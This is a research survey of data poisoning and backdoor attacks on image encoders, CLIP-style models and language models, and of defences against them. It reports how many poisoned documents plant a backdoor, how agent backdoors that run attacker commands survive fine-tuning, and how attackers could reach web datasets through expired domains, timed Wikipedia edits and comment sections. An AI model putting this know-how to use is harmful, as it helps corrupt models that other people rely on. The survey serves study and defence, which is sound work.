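Backdoor attacks work badly when the images to poison are chosen at random. Saha and colleagues put a patch on a random 5% of ImageNet-100, ten times as many images as in their main attack. Accuracy on patched images was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder. The patch appeared on so many kinds of picture that the encoder didn't associate it strongly with any of them.

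An attacker can avoid labelling by grouping similar images automatically. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed features for every image with a self-supervised encoder, sorted the images into clusters, and placed the trigger on images from one cluster. On CIFAR-10, 87% of the images in one cluster belonged to a single class, compared with about 10% for a random selection. Other runs gave 45%, and a few only about 20%. Because the results varied so much between runs, they developed a more stable method, which selects a group of images that closely resemble one another and differ from their nearest neighbours outside the group. Both methods beat random selection by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100.

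This attacker can't choose the target class, which is whichever class most of the group belongs to. The aim is to make the classifier mislabel triggered images, no matter which wrong class it assigns. The attacker needs a complete clean copy of the dataset and a way to get the altered copy to the victim, such as an unofficial download site. This is more access than someone has who can only upload a few pictures.

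Levine and Feizi had used the same kind of automatic grouping for defence. They clustered handwritten digits and needed labels only to name the clusters. An attacker who has no labels can use the same features that let an engineer work with only a few.

### Backdoors in contrastive clustering

Contrastive clustering trains a network to learn features and sort images into groups at the same time, without a classifier. One loss matches views of the same image, and a second puts both views in the same group. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* proposes that the second loss strengthens a backdoor because it also groups images with similar trigger features.

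In the main experiment, each class had its own patch during training, and triggered test images carried a patch from the wrong class. With 10% of the training images poisoned, clustering accuracy on STL-10 was 76.5% for clean images and 10.4% for triggered ones. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten fairly distinct categories, the figures were 88.4% and 73.3%. The patches lowered the ImageNet-10 accuracy of a model trained on clean data by only half a percentage point.

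The attack poisoned 5% to 20% of the dataset, far more than the attacks on encoders did. The attacker is assumed to have no access to labels, but the main experiment assigned patches by class, so it doesn't show that an attacker without labels could do the same. Grouping the images automatically, as Wang and colleagues did, might work in place of labels. Poisoning a single class of ImageNet-10 was less effective and left accuracy on triggered images at 80.5%.

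### Attackers who supply the encoder

Much recent work assumes that the attacker controls training, which threatens people who download an encoder from an untrusted source. In *DSBA*, Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) train a backdoored encoder together with a second network that designs a separate faint trigger for each image. They state that the attack applies only to customers who get their encoder from such a source.

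In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a clean face encoder so that a change to the eyebrows or makeup acts as the trigger. Some filters detect triggered images because their features stay unusually steady when noise is added, so the researchers add a term to the training loss that makes those features unsteady. An attacker who only posts pictures online can't change the victim's loss, so results like these don't show what data poisoning can do. In the Noisy Alignment tests on ImageNet-100, the attacker who chose the training pairs succeeded at least 96% of the time with every method, while Noisy Alignment itself succeeded 65% to 97% of the time. On CIFAR-10, choosing the pairs gave no clear advantage, with success rates of 69% to 80%.

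### Repairing a poisoned encoder

One way to remove a backdoor is distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the poisoned encoder on clean images only. It learns which images the old encoder represents as similar, but because the clean images don't contain the trigger, it isn't trained to copy the old encoder's response to the trigger. Saha and colleagues applied this to MoCo v2 encoders trained on ImageNet-100 with 1% of the images poisoned.

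| Clean images used for distillation | Accuracy on clean images | False positives with patch |
|---|---:|---:|
| No distillation | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| 25% of the dataset | 44.6% | 38 |
| 10% of the dataset | 38.3% | 45 |
| 5% of the dataset | 32.1% | 54 |

Even a small clean set was enough to remove nearly all of the backdoor, but this also removed much of what the encoder had learned. Chen and colleagues found the same with Noisy Alignment, where distillation cut the attack's success rate to below 1% but considerably reduced accuracy.

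For contrastive clustering, distillation raised accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 images from 73.3% to 85.8%, close to the clean model's 89.0%. However, the new network in that test learned from a teacher trained without poisoned data. A defender who already had such a model could use it instead of the poisoned one.

Since composites depend on cropping, the victim could defend against them by cropping less. When Chen and colleagues required each crop to cover at least 80% of the image, Noisy Alignment's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%. Liu, Jia and Gong removed cropping entirely, which stopped most of their attacks but cut STL-10 accuracy from about 72% to 39%.

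Liu, Jia and Gong also tried bagging, which had given large certificates when Liu, Qu and colleagues applied it to classifiers on a trusted encoder. To protect pretraining itself, the defender has to train many encoders. They trained 100, each on 500 images, and had classifiers built on them vote. No attack succeeded in their trials, but accuracy was only 43%. The guarantee again lowers accuracy because each encoder learns from so little data.

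### Finding the poisoned images

Removing the poison before training would avoid these losses. Composites that reuse the same photograph are easy to find because they form tight clusters of similar pixels. But when Liu, Jia and Gong cropped the pictures differently before combining them, their detector missed almost all of the composites.

PatchSearch, an earlier defence, looks for images with a suspicious patch, so it isn't suited to a trigger like CTRL's ripple. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports that PatchSearch found only 23.1% of the poisoned images in the attack by Saha and colleagues. Adding a second step, a classifier trained to recognise poison with the help of 10,000 clean images, raised this to 98.3%.

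The DEFUSE defence doesn't assume any particular kind of trigger. It passes the encoder's features for an image to a diffusion model, which generates a new image from them. A trusted encoder, DINOv2, then compares the new image with the original. A clean photograph of a dog should produce another image of a dog, while a photograph of a dog with a trigger may produce something from the attacker's target class.

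For the patch attack, DEFUSE found 85.2% of the triggered images, and 81.0% of the images it flagged were triggered. For CTRL, the figures were 75.5% and 77.0%. Two of the three other detectors compared did about as well as guessing on both attacks.

These figures look less impressive when few images are poisoned. Random guessing scored about 0.5 on the paper's overall measure of detection, which implies that half the test images contained the trigger. If so, DEFUSE wrongly flagged about 20% of clean images in the patch test. In a dataset of 130,000 images with 1% poisoned, DEFUSE would catch about 1,100 of the 1,300 poisoned images at the same threshold, but would also flag about 25,700 clean ones. Chen and colleagues tested this harder case, with 1% of the data poisoned and each defence allowed to remove at most 10% of the images. Almost every defence failed, and DEFUSE, tested without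 the extra classifier, worked only against a backdoor planted through image captions.

The method also needs a second encoder that the attacker hasn't poisoned. DINOv2 was trained on images collected from the web, so a defender who uses it has to trust another large dataset that nobody has checked image by image.

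## Training runs on captioned images and text

Most of the encoders described so far learned from images alone, but many of the largest models learn from captioned images or text. Researchers often call this training self-supervised because nobody labels the data for it, although people wrote the captions and documents. An attacker who writes some of them can choose what the model learns to predict.

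### Captions as labels

CLIP, the encoder that Liu, Qu and colleagues assumed to be clean in their certificates, learned from pairs of images and captions. One network turns an image into a vector I and another turns a caption into a vector T, both of length 1. For a batch of N pairs, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(I_j\cdot T_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(I_j\cdot T_k/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(I_j\cdot T_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(I_k\cdot T_j/\tau)}\right]$$

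The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image j, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption j. The loss is nearly the same as SimCLR's, with the caption in place of the second view.

The trained model can classify images without a probe, using a method called zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image's vector.

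Every term of the CLIP loss includes a caption, so flipping labels can affect the encoder, unlike in SimCLR, whose loss includes no labels. For example, an attacker could give a picture of a cat the caption "a photo of a plane", which leaves the image unchanged but makes the training target wrong.

### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021) presented the first attacks on training with captioned images in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained CLIP-style models on two collections of captioned internet images, Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a subset of YFCC (15 million pairs).

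In the targeted attack, the attacker chooses one photograph and a wrong class, then adds copies of the photograph to the training data with captions that fit that class. The attacker does not need to perturb the photograph. To have it classified as a basketball, for example, the attacker can reuse captions from the dataset that contain the word "basketball".

The captions have to vary because training can match a photograph with a false caption in two ways. It can move the photograph's vector towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or it can move the caption's vector towards the photograph's, which may leave the photograph's classification unchanged. When the photograph is paired with many different captions, moving its single vector is the easier way to lower the loss. An attacker who poisons supervised learning doesn't have this difficulty, since the labels are fixed categories.

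With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time in zero-shot classification with 1,000 classes. With the same share of poisoned pairs in YFCC, 15 among 15 million, it succeeded 20% of the time. Each success rate comes from 32 trained models, so the difference could be due to chance. The attacks didn't significantly reduce accuracy on other images.

Carlini and Terzis also planted a backdoor by adding a small patch to various images and pairing them with captions for the target class. With 300 such pairs in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01% of the dataset, 50% of attacks on zero-shot classification succeeded. The encoder gave two images with the patch an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images. Saha and colleagues had used a fairly similar number of patched images, about 650, for their backdoor in image-only encoders, but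 those made up 0.5% of a much smaller dataset.

Backdoor attacks work better with false captions but do not require them. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), Bansal, Singhi and colleagues poisoned 1,500 image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions, with "banana" as the target class. When they gave the poisoned images false captions, attacks using a patch, a faint overlay or a slight warping as the trigger each succeeded on at least 99% of test images. When they instead added a trigger to 1,500 images whose original captions mentioned bananas, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. Checking captions against images would not expose this second attack, which *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) classifies as a clean-label attack.

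These models are small by current standards and classified only about 19% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Bansal and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a CLIP model pretrained on 400 million pairs, but they did it by fine-tuning the model on poisoned data. This is easier than hiding the same pairs among the original 400 million, so we can't infer from it how many poisoned pairs an attacker would need in a pretraining run of that size.

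### Ignoring the captions as a defence

The two best-known defences for models trained on captioned images use ordinary self-supervised learning. False captions can't influence an image encoder while it learns only from pairs of views of the same image.

CleanCLIP repairs a model after poisoned pretraining. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model on 100,000 clean pairs, about 3% of the original data, and added one loss for matching two views of an image and another for matching two versions of a caption. Before fine-tuning, the embeddings of an image and the same image with the trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.19, because the encoder's output depended mostly on the trigger. Fine-tuning raised this to about 0.72, close to the 0.80 of a model trained on clean data. The method made every backdoor they tested less successful without lowering accuracy on clean images.

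Adding the same losses during the poisoned pretraining was much less effective. The patch still succeeded 91% of the time and the overlay 99%, because the model was also learning from the false captions. The defence therefore depends on a set of pairs the defender knows to be clean.

CleanCLIP also depends on its augmentations to disrupt the trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that regular patterns such as stripes remain visible after the augmentations, so CleanCLIP doesn't remove the backdoor. Contrastive Poisoning and the ripple trigger from Li and colleagues exploited the same weakness in image-only training.

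SafeCLIP tries to keep the poison out from the start. It comes from Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), whose paper is also called *Better Safe than Sorry* but is unrelated to the one by Tao and colleagues. They found that with 0.01% of pairs poisoned, one pass over the data was enough to make the poisoned pairs look like clean ones, so a defender has to separate them early. The method works as follows:

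1. Train the image encoder and the text encoder separately for five passes, without using the pairing between images and captions.
2. Train on all the pairs once, with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual, so that images and captions begin to line up.
3. Measure the similarity between each image and its caption. Put the pairs that match well in a "safe" set and the rest in a "risky" set.
4. Continue ordinary CLIP training on the safe set. Train on the risky images and captions separately.
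5. Update the safe set regularly and let it grow.

After the first step, a picture of a cat lies near other pictures of cats, and a caption about a plane lies near other captions about planes. A pair that joins that picture with that caption has low similarity, so the method puts it in the risky set.

Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on three datasets, poisoning up to 0.05% of pairs for targeted attacks and up to 0.15% for backdoors. It reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to zero, and that of backdoors from as much as 100% to zero. SafeCLIP also avoided the large loss of accuracy that could occur with RoCLIP, an earlier defence that pairs each image with the most similar caption from a random pool.

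The separation relies on captions that don't fit their images. If a picture of a banana has a trigger but a true caption, there is no mismatch, so in principle the method is less able to detect it. The first step also has a weakness known from image-only backdoors, which is that images with the same patch can form their own cluster. Yang and colleagues try to prevent this by matching each image with its nearest neighbour in a random pool instead of with another view of itself.

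Later detectors try to identify the poisoned pairs directly. The detector in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) needs the defender to already have pretrained image and text encoders, much as DEFUSE needed DINOv2.

### Next words as targets

A language model learns to predict each word of a document from the words before it. For a document of n words, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

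where $w_t$ is word number t. (Real models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Each word is first a target and then part of the input for all the later words. This counts as self-supervised learning.

In training on text, a single edit can both flip a label and perturb an input. If someone changes a true statement in a web page to a false one, the changed word becomes a wrong target and also part of the input for predicting the words that follow. An attacker who writes a whole document controls both the inputs and the targets. To plant a backdoor, the attacker can write documents in which a trigger phrase comes just before the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to produce that behaviour after the trigger.

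An attacker can poison a language model's training text without changing any labels, so the model is still vulnerable even if self-supervised learning escapes mislabelling attacks. The remaining questions are how many documents the attacker needs and whether the planted behaviour survives the rest of training.

### Attacks that survive later training

Before releasing a pretrained language model, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, partly to make it refuse harmful requests. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether a behaviour planted in pretraining would survive both stages. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from the attacker. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same two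 stages on clean data.

| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish when the trigger appears | Up to 100% of replies were gibberish |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt when the trigger appears | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Obeys harmful requests when the trigger appears | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
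| Belief manipulation | Favours one product or a false fact, with no trigger | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The failed jailbreak is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The trigger still changed the models' behaviour, but often made them produce incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour, and that more capable models might learn it.

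They also tried the denial-of-service attack with less poison, and it still worked after later training when the attacker supplied 0.001% of the tokens, about a million out of 100 billion. Since every model trained on the same amount of text, these runs don't show whether the attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number of documents. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, a fixed share of 0.001% would mean 100 million tokens of poison, while a fixed amount would still be one million.

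### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, to separate the effect of that number from the effect of the documents' share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

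The attack was again denial of service. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

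They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a probability of 1%. They compared the models' output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a clear sign of gibberish.

All four model sizes learned the backdoor reliably from 250 poisoned documents, but none did from 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference.

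The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across model sizes, but the larger models were, if anything, slightly easier to poison, even though the poison was a far smaller share of their data. Charts from Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show perplexity rising by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest. The larger models also began to respond after around 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed about 150 to 250.

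A likely reason, as with image backdoors, is that clean documents don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poison by clean data.

Souly et al. found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. For this test, they continued training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. Putting many poisoned examples in one batch made each less effective. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poisoned examples to learn the behaviour.

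The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests only if a trigger followed them, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

### Other behaviours need other numbers

The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that a model producing gibberish is a long way from one that steals data. The gibberish experiments also stopped at the end of pretraining, so they don't show whether a backdoor from 250 documents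 would survive later training.

Two studies from 2026 tested behaviours in agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor meant to make the agent secretly call a tool. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but commonly learned it from about 1,000 or more. This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, though the threshold here was well above 250. The clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 examples, a much narrower range than in the Llama experiment. Near the threshold, success also depended on the random seed.

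In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents with clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The poisoning was meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker. The researchers counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

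With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. The trigger was ordinary text that could occur in some users' own requests. When the trigger was a rare string instead, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Later training on clean data had almost no effect on the backdoor, so it can't be relied on to remove a planted behaviour. In the largest model, the success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

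However, the 0.1% share of poison amounted to roughly 500,000 documents, which is a very large number. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at every model size, and with 2,500 and the rare string, it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model. The documents in this study were about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments, so 2,500 of them contain slightly more tokens than the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. The more complex behaviour was therefore much harder to plant, whether the poison is measured in documents or in tokens.

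The number of poisoned documents alone didn't predict success either. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. These are single runs, and repeated runs in the same study differed widely, so they don't refute the idea that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough across model sizes. But nobody has yet confirmed that idea for this kind of behaviour after full training.

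The evidence on captioned images is also mixed. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attacks CLIP through the captions, enlarged the dataset while keeping the share of poisoned pairs constant. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs and then levelled off, which fits the idea that the number of poisoned pairs matters. But in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million did no better than 3 in 3 million.

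### Where the share still matters

An attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything faces a different problem, because clean text does counteract that. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poisoning raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ followed a power law in the share of poison ε:

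$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

If the loss changed smoothly with the amount of poison, the exponent a would normally be 2. A small share ε of poison would shift the model's weights in proportion to ε. The loss on clean text has zero slope at the weights that minimize it, so a small shift raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Cutting the share of poison tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold.

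The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but informative examples, which a simple smooth model doesn't capture. More clean data reduces the harm whatever the exponent. As with images, clean data protects better against general damage than against backdoors.

### Filtering the text and training further

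The obvious defence for text is to remove poisoned documents before training. The more documents an attacker plants, the larger the share a filter has to catch. In the gibberish experiments, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250. A filter that catches 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, but if the attacker plants 10,000, the filter has to catch 99% to leave the same number. False alarms matter less, since a developer with billions of documents can discard a small percentage of good ones without much harm.

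Zhang and colleagues expect that filters for unpredictable text could catch the gibberish documents and that toxicity filters could catch some of the jailbreak examples. They doubt that common filters would stop the documents for context extraction or belief manipulation, because those are in normal English. They didn't test these predictions. The agent backdoor is harder still to filter out, because Hu and colleagues wrote its most effective poison as ordinary prose.

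Filtering has performed poorly in tests on fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) ran three detectors of unusual text on the questions, the answers or both in a poisoned dataset. Most combinations of detector and text found none of the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports an attack that survived filtering even when the defender knew exactly how it worked. Pretraining data goes through different and often cruder filters, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) sets out to measure how much planted text gets past them.

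Further training on clean text helps somewhat against backdoors. The language-switching backdoor in Pythia faded slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps. All versions of it had worked almost perfectly at first, but how quickly they faded depended on how the poisoned data had been distributed. Souly and colleagues compared only three cases and drew no firm conclusion about why the rates differed.

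The defender has one advantage, as Anthropic points out: attackers have to choose their documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. Attackers are also limited more by the difficulty of getting documents into the training data than by the number they need, since someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, which doesn't require knowing the trigger or finding the poisoned documents.

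## What is known about poisoned data on the real web

In almost every experiment so far, researchers added the poisoned data to the training set themselves. An outside attacker has to get it there through the open web, usually without knowing which pages a developer will collect or keep. Several groups have measured how hard this is, and others have looked for signs that it has already happened.

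### Lapsed links and scheduled snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of how attackers could get poisoned data into web datasets. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from the original addresses. Some website owners let their domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired domain can choose which images later users download from it.

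Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets. Expired domains hosted 0.29% to 1.51% of the images in the seven that pair images with captions, and 3.7% to 6.5% in three older collections of faces. Not all of these domains were for sale, but for $60 a year an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the datasets, or about 41,000 of the roughly 408 million captioned images in LAION-400M. Even a new dataset can include lapsed domains, as COYO-700M did on the day of its release, after nearly a year of collection.

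This attacker can't edit the captions, which stay in the published list. Unlike label flipping, the attack replaces the picture rather than the text, but it can produce the same kind of false pair. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, whose captions already named the class they wanted. A CLIP-style model trained on the altered dataset misclassified the targeted photograph 60% of the time.

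Attackers can also poison datasets built from Wikipedia by timing their edits. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many text datasets use complete copies that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. If a bad edit is live when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy even after volunteers undo it. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned the copies of 6.5% of English articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They expect that editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

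Six of the image datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The most popular download program can check these hashes and discard any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack but also throws away many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites often resize or recompress images, which changes the hash. A looser fingerprint would tolerate such changes, but an attacker could design images to fool it.

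Carlini and colleagues recommended copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each copy back until moderators' corrections could be added. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem.

### Comments on other people's pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* later examined public comment sections, which let an attacker add text to pages that belong to someone else. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used to train language models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced comments with poisoned text in stored copies of pages and ran the copies through an openly published data pipeline.

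The program that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed all the filters. Multiplying the three shares gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker using this route could therefore reach about 0.13% of crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in a recent training set. In earlier experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a gibberish backdoor. To place that many at this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which would have no comment section.

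This comparison probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiments were many times longer. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training, and in a test this removed the gibberish attack. However, about two-thirds of false claims kept their meaning after rewriting.

The researchers also trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from planted text favouring one company over a competitor. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both were fine-tuned on clean examples, the gap was less than 3 percentage points. But Zhang and colleagues had found that a similar bias survived later training, so it is unclear how long such effects last.

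Online adverts proved ineffective for inserting poisoned data into Common Crawl, because their content usually loads through scripts after the page opens, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

### Text published to influence models

Reports of real-world poisoning often treat publishing a false text as proof that a model learned it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) even lists Carlini and colleagues' 2023 work on Wikipedia and LAION among real-world cases, although they edited no articles and served no poisoned images from the domains they bought.

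The best-known campaign is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, and investigators concluded that its apparent aim was to flood training data. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of another Russian operation, in which 73 leaked documents show that a contractor planned Wikipedia-style sites to influence search engines and chatbots. At least three of the sites went online before the hosting company blocked them.

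Some Pravda material has reached Common Crawl, a web archive used as a source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. These are a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages, and a developer might filter them out. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned them, because it used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared.

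For older material, DFRLab gave the model the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce articles from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. A text's presence in Common Crawl is therefore poor evidence that a model learned it. If a model reproduces a text word for word, the text was probably in its training data, but this doesn't show that the model's answers to other questions changed.

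### Evidence that published text changed a model

The strongest evidence about poisoned data on the real web concerns ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword.

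The training data of commercial models is secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised this material. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, one of the researchers, later reported substantially higher rates for newer models.

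To test the effect of scripted, state-controlled news, researchers trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the result wasn't simply due to training on more Chinese news.

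The link to commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues report on the study's website that, in a blinded comparison, annotators judged a model's answer in Chinese more favourable to China than its answer in English 75.3% of the time. Chinese text that the state did not write could also cause some of that difference. Across 37 countries, models gave more favourable answers about governments with tighter control of the media when asked in the local language, but this is a correlation.

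Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. If so, the case shows that widely published text can shift a model, but it isn't poisoning in the usual sense, because nobody wrote the articles to corrupt training data.

The balance of sources can also change without anyone publishing more. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) traced state media in FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. In English, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share has risen sharply since late 2024, mainly because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. State media of all kinds made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of pages in Uyghur. An attacker would need far fewer pages to become a major source in a language with so little text online.

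### Chatbots that search the web

Many chatbots look up web pages while answering, so a false page can affect an answer without being in the training data. This makes tests of chatbots hard to interpret. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the report for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers as repeating the claims even though they flagged them as false. In their own test, four chatbots repeated the false claims in 5% of 416 answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%.

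The citations came almost entirely from questions on obscure topics that few reliable sources had covered. Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps in coverage data voids and consider them a better explanation than deliberate manipulation of training. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found a much higher rate of about 70% for two newer models. But GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and its result is also evidence about search.

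A Reddit group with 46,000 followers posts false text to poison AI models. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes only one success, in which the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies appeared in a search engine's AI summary. A search company can correct such an error by blocking the source page, but a developer may have to retrain a model that has learned it.

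### No confirmed attack on an image encoder

There appears to be no confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a publicly released image encoder through web data. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners and then served different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions, but its new owner was a domain reseller showing adverts. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed by April 2022. The researchers checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They searched for only one kind of attack in two datasets, so other kinds of attack, or attacks on other datasets, can't be ruled out.

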